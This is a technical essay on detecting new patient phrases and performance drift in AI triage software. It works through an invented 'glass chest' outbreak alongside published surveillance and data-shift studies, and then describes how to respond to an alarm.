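Location data is available immediately. Suppose the service covers ten districts of equal size and five of the six messages come from one of them. The phrase would normally appear in that district once in ten weeks on average, so the chance of five or more uses in one week is about 0.00000008. The service must now check 200,000 combinations of phrase and district, which lowers the corrected threshold to 0.00000025, but the probability is still below it in the first week. The service can check age groups in the same way, which would help with a drug that mainly young people use.

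If the six patients were scattered across the districts, splitting the data by district would not help, and the extra comparisons would make the threshold harder to reach.

### New combinations of familiar words

Counting phrases depends on patients repeating the same words in the same order, so it treats "glass chest" and "chest feels like glass" as different phrases. A topic model can group such messages because it ignores word order and learns which words tend to occur together. A topic is a list of words with a probability for each. One topic might have high probabilities for "vomiting", "nausea" and "diarrhea", and another for "cough" and "breath".

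An ordinary topic model learns the most common themes, so it would absorb a handful of odd messages into an existing topic. *Semantic Scan* (Maurya, Dyer and colleagues, 2016) changes the procedure to make new themes stand out. It learns one set of topics from past complaints and a second set from the last few days, then refits the second set while holding the first fixed. Because the old topics account for the ordinary part of the recent messages, the new topics shift towards whatever the old ones fit poorly.

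In the invented case, "glass" appears with "cut" and "stitches" in past messages, and "chest" appears with "pain". A new topic could group "glass" with "chest", "tight" and "stairs".

The program then assigns each complaint to its most probable topic and looks for groups of patients with more complaints on a new topic than expected. If C is the number of complaints in a group and B the number expected, the score is

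$$F = C \log\frac{C}{B} + B - C \quad \text{if } C > B, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

If the service expects one use of "glass chest" and records six, the score is 5.8. If it expects 0.1 uses in a district and records five, the score is 14.7, although the count is smaller. The search tries many groups and reports the highest scores, so nobody has to guess in advance where the outbreak will be.

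Maurya and colleagues tested this on about 340,000 emergency visits to ten hospitals around Pittsburgh. They removed all complaints with a given diagnosis code, then put some back to simulate an outbreak. At a rate of one false alarm a month, the program found 92% of 100 outbreaks, after an average of five days. Three other topic models found 77–81% and took at least a day longer.

But the simulated patients arrived in the pattern of an airborne anthrax attack and described their symptoms in words that nurses already used. A slang term that spreads among a few dozen people may be harder to find.

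### The New York City study

Nobles, Lall and colleagues (2022), in *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats*, extended the method into multidimensional semantic scan, or MUSES. They ran it on more than 28 million visits to 53 New York City hospitals between 2010 and 2016. They derived 25 "static" topics from nurses' past free-text complaints and 25 "emerging" topics from the latest three hours of complaints, although some large hospitals needed up to 50 static topics.

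For each emerging topic, the program searched every combination of arrival window (one to three hours), hospital (one or all), age (a range of neighbouring groups) and sex (men, women or both). It did not use the patients' age, sex or hospital to learn the topics. Because the program searched so many combinations, the researchers compared the best score with the best scores from randomised data.

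The comparison method used the same scoring but treated each word separately. Staff at the city's health department rated the 500 highest-scoring clusters from each method, without knowing which method had produced them. They judged 320 of the MUSES clusters (64%) and 246 of the comparison clusters (49.2%) to be meaningful. To find 100 meaningful clusters, staff would have had to read 159 from MUSES or 225 from the comparison method.

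A cluster can count as "meaningful" without mattering to public health, though. Among the top 200 MUSES clusters, staff rated only 26 as highly relevant to public health, compared with 17 for single words. Another 102 were real groups of similar patients that didn't interest the department, including 28 clusters of car accident victims and 8 of drunk patients. The remaining 72 came from things like misspellings. A triage service should expect a similar mix, in which most alarms are real but unimportant.

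The study has two other limits. It can't estimate sensitivity, because nobody knows how many events both methods missed. The researchers also derived the static topics for this comparison from a sample of all six years, including the period they were searching, so the test did not reproduce what staff would have seen at the time. This probably mattered little, since a rare event hardly affects 25 broad topics.

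In a second experiment, staff looked at the five highest-scoring clusters from two versions of MUSES every day from January to September 2016 and marked each one as worth monitoring, worth ignoring or meaningless. The researchers left one version unchanged and updated the other every two weeks, adding the marked topics to its fixed set. The updated version kept searching for the monitored topics and stopped searching for the ignored ones.

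The version with feedback found 49 highly relevant clusters, while the unchanged version found 32. It also showed staff only 3 clusters resembling ones they had already dismissed, compared with 78 for the unchanged version. But 18 of the 49 belonged to topics that staff had asked it to monitor, such as smoke inhalation, so repeats of familiar events contributed a lot to the larger count. The other 31 came from emerging topics, about as many as the unchanged version found in total. Variety is a better sign of the ability to find new events, and the version with feedback found 24 kinds of relevant event while the unchanged version found 18.

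Staff feedback could also hide a new meaning. Suppose staff mark cuts from broken glass as a topic to ignore. If a "glass chest" message shares enough words with that topic, the program will assign it there and exclude it from the search. A triage service would do better to lower the rank of such topics instead of dropping them.

The researchers later ran MUSES on the first wave of COVID-19. Of the 33 highest-scoring clusters between March and June 2020, 29 fell between 18 March and 5 April and were probably all COVID-19. Only 10 of those 29 contained "covid", "coronavirus" or "19". The others contained common words like "cough" and "fever", so a large enough surge in familiar complaints can form an emerging topic even without new vocabulary.

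Martinez, Rozova and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing*, say that MUSES found COVID-19 clusters early. That seems overstated, because the earliest of the 33 clusters dates from 17 March and New York had confirmed its first case on 1 March. The list ranks clusters by score, which favours the peak of the wave, so smaller early clusters may have ranked below these 33.

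Nobles and colleagues built MUSES to find outbreaks, and its use for auditing triage software is an inference from these results. The most obvious obstacle is that MUSES searches for patients who arrive within three hours of one another. One of its clusters was nine people who had drunk tainted coffee, but six "glass chest" patients spread over a week would probably never arrive in the same three-hour window. A triage service would have to use windows of several days, and the New York results don't show how well that would work. It would also have to check how its software rated the patients in each cluster, which MUSES doesn't do.

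The researchers estimate that the method takes 20–30 minutes of computing for each day's visits, a few minutes of reading, and several hours of computing every few months to update the static topics. The update needs care because it can make last month's new phrase part of the background that the method treats as normal.

### Messages unlike earlier ones

Topic models still need patients to share some words. Embeddings can group messages with no words in common, such as "breathing through a wet sock" and "lungs won't fill". Chang, Hong and Taylor (2020), in *Generating contextual embeddings for emergency department chief complaints*, showed how to learn embeddings from emergency complaints. To build an alarm, a service could compare each new message x with every past message and record how different it is from the nearest one:

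$$\text{novelty}(x) = 1 - \max_i \cos\big(e(x),\, e(x_i)\big)$$

It would then collect the messages with high novelty and check whether several of them are close together. A single odd message could be a joke or a typo, but a growing group is worth reading.

This method would catch a new illness that patients describe in many different ways. It would probably miss "glass chest", whose embedding lies close to those of past messages about broken glass. It also takes more storage and computation than counting, because the service has to store an embedding for every past message and recompute all of them when it changes the embedding model, since distances from two models aren't comparable. A nurse who receives the alarm sees a group of messages but no word or phrase that explains why the program picked them.

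The closest tested method measures how badly patients fit known diseases. Aronis and colleagues' ILI Tracker extracts up to 79 clinical findings from reports by emergency physicians and nurses. It then calculates how probable the day's findings are, given four known respiratory viruses and a category for everything else, and flags the day if that probability is lower than on nearly all of the previous 60 days.

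When Aronis and colleagues ran ILI Tracker on past records from Pittsburgh, it flagged 25 August 2014, when eight of the ten worst-fitting patients had respiratory symptoms. It flagged four more days in the week from 2 September. A standard statistical method detected the change 14 days later than ILI Tracker did. The researchers think the cause was enterovirus D68, which was spreading among American children at the time, but they inferred this from the timing and symptoms. A weaker signal in November remains unexplained.

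ILI Tracker helps reviewers by identifying the patients who fit worst. But it uses a fixed list of findings, so a patient who reports "glass chest" would stand out only if a clinician had also recorded breathlessness or low oxygen.

### Old phrases with new neighbours

None of these methods works well if an old phrase changes its meaning without becoming more common. The words around it may still change, so for each phrase, an analyst can compare the other words in past and recent messages that contain it.

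In the invented case, the service has about 52 uses of "glass chest" from the past year. Suppose 2 of them mention breathing, tightness or stairs, compared with 4 of the 6 uses from the first week of the outbreak. Fisher's exact test puts the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance at about 0.0005. With 20,000 phrases to check, that isn't enough to trigger an alarm on its own. But this evidence is independent of the rise in the count, so a phrase that becomes more common and also appears in new contexts deserves attention sooner.

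The analyst in this example knew to look for breathing words. A general method has to compare all the words around the phrase between periods, either with the same divergence that Aamer and colleagues used or by comparing the phrase's average embedding in each period. A language model such as BERT gives a phrase a different embedding in each sentence, so the average should change when patients begin to use the phrase differently. With only six uses, either comparison would be very noisy.

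The method fails completely when the whole message is "glass chest". It also fails when the nurse has replaced the patient's words with "cut from broken glass", so a service has good reason to keep the patient's original text.

### LLM-based versions

For a review, Martinez and colleagues searched in December 2024 for work since 2022 and found only three papers on detecting new diseases in clinical text. Two are the New York study and ILI Tracker. The third sorted 93,555 patient records into known and unknown infections. None used an LLM, and all three tested their methods on past records. Martinez and colleagues call for techniques that can adapt as terminology changes.

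More recent studies suggest that a detection system could use LLMs to extract symptoms. In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, Pak, Kanjilal and colleagues (2025) used LLMs to extract symptoms from the admission notes of 104,248 patients with possible infections. The models were about as accurate as physicians, and the researchers then grouped the patients into seven syndromes. Trained classifiers can also extract symptoms, but *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms* points out that they adapt slowly to new diseases because they need many expert-labelled examples.

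But an LLM that can extract symptoms may still miss a new word for one. If it records "glass chest" as a cut, the phrase is lost before any alarm can count it. It seems safer to count phrases in the original text first and use an LLM afterwards, for example to check whether 20 old messages containing a flagged phrase seem to describe the same thing as the new ones. This comparison is easier than knowing the phrase in advance, but a service would need to test it before relying on it.

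### Reading the flagged messages

All of these methods end with a person reading messages. In New York, health department epidemiologists saw a ranked list of clusters, the complaints in each and a chart of the topic's main words. A triage service should involve a triage nurse, who can judge whether the messages might describe an emergency, and someone who knows how the patients talk. A drug outreach worker, for example, might recognise "glass chest" at once.

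The reviewers should see old and new uses of the phrase side by side, with the urgency the software assigned each patient. If they still can't tell what the phrase means, the quickest way to find out is to ring one of the patients and ask. A later section covers what to do once they confirm a new meaning.

They also need to rule out ordinary explanations for a cluster, such as one nurse's repeated typing error or a hospital's new record software. *Detecting Changes in Chief Complaint Word Count* (Sell, Mathes and Paladini) tracked the length of complaints in New York to find changes in how hospitals recorded them. If complaints at one hospital suddenly double in length, the hospital is more likely to have changed its form than to be seeing a new disease.

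Misspellings create false new words and split a real one into several rare versions. Nobles and colleagues ran the complaints through a program that standardises medical terms, then through a spell checker, and separated joined words such as "COLDCOUGH". An expert panel had earlier found the first program's corrections 96% accurate. But a spell checker is designed to replace unfamiliar words with familiar ones, so it could turn "scromiting" into "vomiting". The service should search both the original and the corrected text, and use the corrections mainly to group variants together.

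A low count doesn't prove that an expression is rare among patients. *Knowledge discovery for Deep Phenotyping serious mental illness* notes that clinicians tend to record established symptoms and may mention others only in passing. They won't record a new expression consistently until someone shows that it matters, and that is hard to show from records in which it seldom appears.

Reviewers don't usually need to know who the patients are. For ILI Tracker, an approved intermediary removed identifying details before the researchers received the records. A triage service can do the same, show reviewers only the few words around a flagged phrase, and leave the key to patients' identities with the clinical staff who may have to call them. It can also hide any phrase that only one or two patients have used, since it may be a name or may identify the person who wrote it. In a small cluster, the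 combination of age, sex, hospital and arrival hour may also identify a patient. Software that removes names may mistake an unfamiliar word for a name and delete it, so the service should count words and phrases before removing names.

### Terms from outside the service

A service can also learn about a phrase before its own patients use it. Poison centres take calls from the public and from doctors about drugs and chemicals, so they often hear a product's street name early. Public health alerts describe new outbreaks and sometimes include the words patients use. Patient groups also coin terms, such as "long COVID" in 2020. New York's health department already adds temporary categories to its monitoring when outside organisations ask for them.

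A warning of this kind also lets a service raise an alarm after fewer uses of a phrase. If a poison centre tells the invented service to watch for "glass chest", the service tests one phrase instead of 20,000. It can then raise an alarm at four uses in a week, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The phrase passes that threshold in the first week.

Health departments can count phrases across many hospitals and find those too rare for any one hospital to notice. If ten hospitals each see one "glass chest" patient, none of them has a reason to investigate, but a department that sees all ten cases does. *Emergency department syndromic surveillance systems* (Hughes, Edeghere and colleagues, 2020) found 115 systems in 15 countries and territories that collect emergency department data for public health, usually analyzing it daily.

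## Detecting changes in patients and in accuracy

Counting phrases can help a service find new ones such as "glass chest", but it won't show that patients are getting older, that a hospital has changed its complaint codes, or that the software misses more emergencies than it did last year. To detect these changes, the service has to monitor the system's inputs, its ratings, and the results for patients, checked against labels. Inputs and ratings are available immediately for every patient, but only labels show whether the ratings were right, and they arrive later and for fewer patients.

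### Comparing new patients with old ones

The simplest check on inputs is the population stability index, which compares how common each category used to be with how common it is now. If p is a category's old share and q its new share, then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{\text{categories}} (q - p)\,\ln\frac{q}{p}$$

The index is 0 when no share has changed. A category adds to it whether its share grows or shrinks, because q − p and ln(q/p) always have the same sign. By convention, 0.1 to 0.25 counts as a moderate change and anything above 0.25 as a large one. For a numerical input such as age, the analyst first divides patients into bands. A new category has an old share of 0, which leaves the formula undefined, so it is better to list new complaint codes separately.

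In the second week of the invented outbreak, the software codes all 30 extra "glass chest" patients as wounds. Wounds rise from 350 of 7,000 complaints (5.0%) to 380 of 7,030 (5.4%). With only two categories, wounds and everything else, the index is

$$(0.054-0.050)\ln\frac{0.054}{0.050} + (0.946-0.950)\ln\frac{0.946}{0.950} \approx 0.0003$$

That is about a three-hundredth of the lower threshold. For the index to reach 0.1, wounds would have to make up about 14% of complaints, or more than 700 extra patients a week. Reducing the threshold wouldn't help much, because an extra 30 wounds, like an extra 30 mentions of "chest", would be hard to distinguish from ordinary weekly variation.

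The index also looks at one input at a time, so it can miss a change in how inputs combine. A two-sample test can compare whole patients. One common choice is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs a function k that scores how similar two patients are:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(\text{old},\text{old})} + \overline{k(\text{new},\text{new})} - 2\,\overline{k(\text{old},\text{new})}$$

Each bar means an average over pairs of patients. If nothing has changed, new patients resemble old ones as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to 0. To see how large the result could get by chance, the analyst shuffles the "old" and "new" tags many times and recalculates it each time. The test also works on embeddings, so a service can apply it to free text.

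It needs a lot of patients, though, and a small clinic could wait months for enough of them. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tried it on chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario, using both the images and a model's predictions from them. With 4,000 images in each group, the test detected a change when the researchers drew an extra 5% of the new group from patients aged 18–35, but it took an extra 30% for patients over 65 and an extra 40% for men. With 500 images in each group, it never detected the extra men.

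An analyst can also train a classifier to tell old patients from new ones. If its AUROC is 0.5 on patients it wasn't trained on, it can't distinguish the two groups. If the AUROC is higher, the analyst can check which inputs the classifier used to identify the new patients. This method wouldn't find "glass chest" either. Even a classifier that recognised all 30 messages would do no better than chance on the other 7,000, so its AUROC would be about 0.502.

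### Six years at a Perth hospital

In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, published in July 2026, Williams, Sinha and colleagues show how these measures behave in a real emergency department, using records of 589,310 visits to one hospital in Perth, Australia. They trained a model to predict admission on the 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017, then tested it on each quarter from 2018 to 2023. Its inputs included age, triage category, presenting complaint and the time since the patient's last visit. The nurse's free text contributed only vital signs and 16 flags for terms such as "collapse" and "seizure", so new slang could hardly have reached the model.

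The stability index for the presenting complaint was above 0.25 in all but one of the 24 quarters. Chance can't explain this, because with about 19,000 visits a quarter, random variation would produce an index of only about 0.01, even for a list of 150 complaints. The index can't show whether patients' illnesses changed or staff started choosing different codes for the same illnesses. The time since the last visit changed moderately at first, then a lot in most quarters after 2020. The indices for age, triage category and vital signs all stayed below 0.1.

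The researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish 2016–2017 visits from later ones, and its AUROC was 0.701. They trained it on the entire dataset, so this figure is too high if they also tested it on those records.

An alarm set at 0.25 would therefore have been on almost continuously for six years. Yet the admission model's average AUROC over those years was 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 in the training period. It fell to 0.844 in one quarter, but anyone watching only the average would have missed this.

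Calibration meanwhile got worse. The expected calibration error, the average gap between the risks a model predicts and the rates that occur, rose from 0.012 to 0.047. The AUROC can't detect this because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Adding five percentage points to every patient's predicted risk, for example, would leave it unchanged.

Bed planners would have noticed the error. The researchers forecast each day's admissions by adding up patients' predicted risks, and these forecasts were off by an average of 7.42 beds. With about 208 visits a day, that is 3.6 percentage points per patient.

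The researchers then repeated the test with models that they retrained every quarter or every half-year on all the records so far:

| | 2016–2017 | 2018–2023, never retrained | 2018–2023, retrained half-yearly | 2018–2023, retrained quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Average daily bed error | 0.04 | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |
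| Sensitivity | 57.2% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| Specificity | 92.9% | 90.8% | 95.4% | 95.1% |

(The paper's abstract swaps the two bed errors for the retrained models.) Retraining removed nearly half of the calibration error, and retraining four times a year was no better than twice a year. The bed error grew over the years even in the retrained models. One likely reason is that every retraining used all the records since 2016, so the latest patients made up a small part of the training data. All the measures worsened most in the first quarter of 2022, during Western Australia's first major wave of COVID-19.

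The last two rows, which matter most for triage, are less encouraging. Retraining reduced false alarms but did not raise sensitivity, so the retrained models missed about as many admitted patients as the old one. Admission is also only a loose proxy for urgency. The study gives good reason to check calibration as well as AUROC, but it doesn't show that retraining would reduce under-triage.

### The system's own ratings

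The share of patients that a system rates as urgent is as easy to monitor as its inputs and sometimes more useful. Hundreds of a hospital's inputs can change without affecting the ratings, but a change that shifts the ratings has at least reached something that staff act on. For example, the number of Michigan's sepsis alerts jumped when COVID-19 arrived.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used a model's outputs to detect changes in patient data. They studied 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, their model estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks, using 91 inputs such as laboratory tests and imaging reports. The detector used the MMD test to compare the model's outputs for two groups of patients, and it needed no labels. They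 chose this combination of model outputs and the MMD test because it had worked best at detecting artificial changes to the data.

The detector did not respond to a change in the mix of men and women, and the model was about equally accurate for both sexes. It also did not respond when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which detects heart damage. It did respond to patients from nursing homes, to a move from community hospitals to academic ones, and to changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for clots).

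The researchers then used the recorded deaths to measure how much accuracy the model had lost. After the changes in blood testing, its AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. It fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases after the D-dimer change. After the move to academic hospitals, it fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over.

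The paper's title refers to detecting *harmful* shifts, but the detector found only that the outputs had changed. The researchers needed data on the deaths to establish that the change was harmful, because a correct response to sicker patients would also change the outputs.

The result also depended on the period examined. The detector found no change when it compared the pandemic as a whole with earlier years, but with a moving 14-day window it detected one in April 2020.

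The paper also reports that updating the model after each alarm worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. Compared with leaving the model unchanged, updating after alarms reportedly raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic. This is hard to believe because an AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, which is close to guessing. In the diagnostic groups for which the paper gives figures, it scored between 0.75 and 0.87.

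Watching the ratings wouldn't reveal the "glass chest" problem, because the system rates only about 8 more patients as urgent than in an ordinary week.

### Labels that come late or never

A hospital knows within hours whether it has admitted a patient, but it may take days or weeks to learn that a patient it sent home was seriously ill, and it often never finds out. The patient may go to a different hospital, die at home, or recover without telling anyone. Subasri and colleagues counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died there the next day would count as a survivor.

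These gaps make a triage system look better than it is, because the patients it rates too low are the most likely to go home without tests. Suppose the invented service learns about every urgent patient it catches but only half of those it misses. In an ordinary week, it would know of 630 catches and 35 misses and would calculate its sensitivity as 94.7% instead of the true 90%. In the second week of the outbreak, it would know of 638 catches and 41 misses and would calculate 94.0%. The apparent fall is about half the true one.

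Linking records with other hospitals and with the death register would fill some of the gaps. The service can also phone a random sample of the patients it rated as non-urgent. This gives a fair estimate of how many emergencies it misses overall, but it is a poor way to find a small group. Roughly 6,400 patients a week are rated non-urgent, and only about 22 of them report "glass chest", so a sample of 200 would include fewer than one of these on average. If the phrase counts have already flagged the expression, the service can phone all 22.

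Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, discuss ways to monitor a model with fewer labels. One is to use an outcome that is known sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, and another is to have experts check the cases the model is least certain about. Those checks could miss "glass chest", since a model can be confidently wrong about familiar words.

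A sample of labels can also go out of date when the mix of patients changes. In an example adapted from Kore and colleagues, a hospital checks 90 alerts for men and 10 for women every month, to match its mix of patients. It finds 7 false alerts among the men and 2 among the women, or 9% in total. If the patients later become 90% women, the true rate of false alerts rises to about 19%. But the hospital will keep finding 9% until someone notices the change in the inputs and adjusts the sample.

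### An average that hides a failing group

Suppose now that the invented service does learn every outcome. In the second week of the outbreak, it catches 638 of 720 urgent patients, so its sensitivity falls from 90% to 88.6%. The standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{720}} \approx 0.011$$

or 1.1 percentage points. The fall is 1.4 points, and a week at least this bad would come along by chance about once in nine weeks. Nobody would investigate it.

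The system catches 8 of the 20 affected patients, or 40%. It serves the other 700 urgent patients as well as before, and there are so many of them that the failure is hard to see in the overall rate.

To detect the overall fall reliably, the service has to collect more patients. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall (its power), the number of urgent patients with known outcomes is

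$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} + 0.842\sqrt{0.886 \times 0.114}}{0.9 - 0.886}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}000$$

At 720 a week, this takes roughly four weeks, plus the delay before labels arrive. If the outbreak stays the same size, the system will have rated about 50 urgent "glass chest" patients too low by then.

If the service looks only at patients who used the phrase, six urgent cases are enough to detect a large drop in sensitivity. At the usual sensitivity of 90%, the system would miss three or more of the six only 1.6% of the time. At 40%, it would miss that many 82% of the time.

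The service may not need to know the phrase if it tracks sensitivity separately for each complaint code. Suppose 20 of the 350 ordinary wound complaints are urgent and the system catches 18 of them. With the outbreak, 40 wound complaints are urgent and the system catches 26, so its sensitivity for wounds drops from 90% to 65%. If its true sensitivity were still 90%, the probability of a result this bad would be about 0.00002, low enough to stand out even if the service checks 50 codes every week.

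Splitting results up like this can make them noisy. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of patients from different hospitals, average scores across all diagnoses moved by less than 3%. Scores for single diagnoses were more sensitive to such changes, but also very noisy.

### Adding up small losses

A service that tests each week separately discards useful information. One week with ten extra misses means little, but five such weeks in a row are suspicious. Control charts deal with this by accumulating the deviations. In a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, the running total S after week t is

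$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + m_t - e_t - k\big)$$

where m is the number of urgent patients the system missed that week, e is the number it would normally miss, and k is an allowance for chance. The chart raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h.

In the invented outbreak, m is 82 and e is 72, which is 10% of 720. The weekly number of misses varies by about 8 by chance. A common choice is to set the allowance k at half of this, or 4, and the threshold h at four times this, or 32. Each week of the outbreak then adds about 6 to the total, and the alarm comes in the sixth week. In ordinary times, subtracting the allowance keeps returning the total to 0, so a false alarm occurs only about once in six years. With a threshold of 22, the alarm would come after about four weeks, but there would be a false alarm about every 20 months.

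That is no faster than the single test on 3,000 patients, but nobody has to guess when the outbreak began or decide in advance which weeks to compare. The chart also works far better on a small group. A chart for wounds alone, set up in the same way, would pass its threshold as soon as the first bad week's labels arrived.

The chart needs a sound estimate of the normal number of misses and timely labels. If the service updates the chart before all of the week's missed patients have been identified, m is too low and the total can stay near 0.

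### The case for formal tests

Dolin and colleagues cite a review reporting that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after deployment. They describe existing checks as manual and sporadic, often done by clinicians looking at averages. They propose replacing these checks with hypothesis tests whose error rates the hospital chooses in advance.

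They keep two questions apart. One is whether the data have changed, for which the null hypothesis is that old and new patients come from the same distribution. The other is whether performance M has dropped by more than a tolerable margin τ:

$$H_0: M_{\text{old}} - M_{\text{new}} \le \tau \qquad H_1: M_{\text{old}} - M_{\text{new}} > \tau$$

A hospital has to choose τ before it sees the results, based on how large a drop would matter clinically. Choosing it in advance prevents the hospital from explaining away a bad month and gives a regulator something to check.

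Testing whether the data have changed is of limited use, because patients always change a little and a busy hospital has enough of them to make a trivial change statistically significant. At Perth, such a test on the presenting complaint would probably have rejected the null hypothesis in every quarter. The margin in the performance test avoids this problem, but it can hide a lasting drop in sensitivity. If the invented service tolerates a drop of 2 points in overall sensitivity, the "glass chest" outbreak will never count as a failure, however long it lasts, because the drop is only 1.4 points.

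Because averages can hide changes within groups, Dolin and colleagues suggest recording whether each prediction was right, then testing whether the errors have moved to different kinds of patient, even if the total is unchanged. They also suggest searching for the group, above some minimum size, for which the model's performance has dropped most. They leave open how to do this with few labels. A search through many groups, like one through many phrases, also has to allow for chance findings.

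The paper argues for an approach but doesn't test it on patients, and it leaves out LLMs. The statistical tests assume that patients within each period are independent of one another, which isn't true when a whole school catches the same virus.

### Changed patients or a changed meaning

When an alarm goes off, it helps to know whether the patients have changed or the same complaint has become more dangerous. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by running two monitors side by side. One tracks only the inputs, while the other measures how far each prediction was from the true outcome, which requires labels.

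Both monitors work like a gambler. For each new case, the monitor calculates a p-value for how strange it is compared with earlier cases. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that they aren't, and each result multiplies the stake by

$$1 + \varepsilon\,(p - 0.5)$$

where ε is −1, 0 or 1, depending on whether the gambler expects a low value, makes no bet or expects a high one. The gambler can use only past p-values to decide. If nothing has changed, no strategy makes money on average, and the probability that the stake *ever* reaches 100 is at most 1%. A weekly test at the 5% level, by contrast, would give a false alarm about every 20 weeks.

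If the input monitor goes off first, the other monitor adapts. It gives more weight to those earlier cases that resemble the new ones, so that a change in the mix of patients doesn't trigger an alarm by itself. The combination of alarms then suggests a cause:

| Monitor of inputs | Monitor that uses outcomes | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | A mild change in inputs, to which the method has adapted |
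| Alarm | Alarm | A change in inputs too large to adapt to |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

Prinster and colleagues tested this on public data about medical spending, bicycle sharing and superconductors. After a concept shift, the monitor that uses outcomes needed 116 to 190 cases on average to raise an alarm, while an older method with a comparable guarantee against false alarms needed 537 to 803. None of the tests used triage data. The paper also describes how a new microbe that causes especially severe illness in children could cause a sepsis model to make errors, but that example is hypothetical.

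If the invented service ran WATCH on complaint codes, the input monitor would not raise an alarm, because the share of wounds hardly changes. The other monitor would eventually detect that too many "wounds" were urgent. This combination indicates concept shift, which would be the right diagnosis. But detection would probably take much longer than in the published tests, because the change affects only 0.4% of complaints.

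The table is less reliable for diagnosing the cause of alarms during a large outbreak. COVID-19 changed both who came to hospital and what a cough meant. Both monitors would probably have gone off, and the table would have given changed inputs as the only cause. An input monitor that stays quiet doesn't prove that the inputs are unchanged, since it may have had too few patients to detect a change.

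Dolin and colleagues object that this family of methods can't tell a change in inputs from concept shift, but WATCH largely solves this problem. They also point out that hospital patients who arrive close together tend to be alike, which breaks the assumptions behind the p-values. This objection still holds, though it also applies to their own tests.

### What an alarm on inputs is good for

A system's overall error rate depends on how common each input is and on how often the system gets that input wrong:

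$$\text{error rate} = \sum_x P(x) \times \text{error}(x)$$

An alarm on inputs shows that P(x), the distribution of inputs, has changed. The error rate rises if the system now receives more inputs that it handles badly, and falls if it receives more easy ones.

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, analysed dispatchers' free-text notes on 2,574,230 emergency calls in Valencia between 2014 and 2025, and trained models to predict from the text whether the patient's life was in immediate danger. The embeddings of the notes shifted noticeably in March 2020. This shift would have justified an alarm from an input monitor, yet the models did better on calls from 2020 than on those from any other year, whichever years they were trained on. The researchers' explanation is that lockdown removed many of the usual injuries and routine calls, which left a more uniform set of cases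 that were easier to classify.

An earlier shift in the same notes hurt accuracy. The dispatch service changed its protocols and record system at the end of 2014, and models trained only on notes from before the change did worst on later calls. The embeddings also shifted with the seasons every year, so a service that compares January with July will get an alarm even if only the season has changed.

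Kore and colleagues also found that, in the first wave of COVID-19, the MMD test detected a change in the chest X-rays while the model's average AUROC stayed stable. The stable AUROC offers limited reassurance because the model looked for 14 findings that didn't include COVID-19. It could keep recognising all 14 without identifying the new disease.

In other hospitals, changes in inputs have coincided with losses of accuracy. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, studied 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The data fell into two periods, before and after the hospital adopted a new version of its diagnosis codes, and models that predicted death did worse when trained on one period and tested on the other. But the hospital switched codes only once, and the dates are accurate only to within about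 a year, so anything else that changed in those years could explain the drop equally well.

An alarm on inputs is therefore best used as a reason to collect labels. It requires few resources and can show a change in the patients, the codes or the record system while there is still time to check a sample of cases. Monitoring the ratings is better for catching faults that directly affect staff, such as a doubling of alerts or a day on which the system rates nobody as urgent. Only results checked against labels can show that patients are coming to harm, and the service has to break these results down by group because the system can fail a small group badly without noticeably changing the average.

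A triage system can also be unsafe when input monitoring raises no alarm. In the "glass chest" outbreak, the stability index stays at 0.0003 while the system misses 12 of 20 emergencies.

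## Responding to an alarm and updating the system

Suppose mentions of "glass chest" pass the alarm threshold early in the second week of the invented outbreak, and a nurse reads the flagged messages. The service has to confirm that the change is real, have clinicians review the affected patients, estimate how many of them the system under-triaged, and contact those still at risk. It then has to contain the fault, repair it, retest the system and record its decisions.

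As a precaution, the service should send every new message containing the phrase to a nurse as soon as the alarm goes off, without waiting for confirmation. At four or five messages a day, this adds little work, and the service can stop if the alarm turns out to be false.

### Finding the patients

Besides ruling out typing errors and new record forms, the reviewers should check that the software hasn't changed by running a saved set of last month's messages through it again. If the ratings match the old ones, the change is in the messages. If three unconnected patients then report by phone that their chests felt tight after using the same inhaled product, the reviewers have enough reason to act.

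Clinicians next look up every patient who has used the phrase or a close variant, such as "chest like glass". They should search back several weeks, because the first patients wrote in before the count was high enough to notice. They should also judge each patient's urgency before they see the software's rating, which could sway them.

In practice, reviewing and contacting patients is mostly one job. By the end of the second week, the system has rated 22 of that week's 30 extra patients as non-urgent, and some of them may be at home with falling oxygen levels. A nurse should phone all 22 before anyone calculates any statistics, starting with those who mentioned breathing or stairs.

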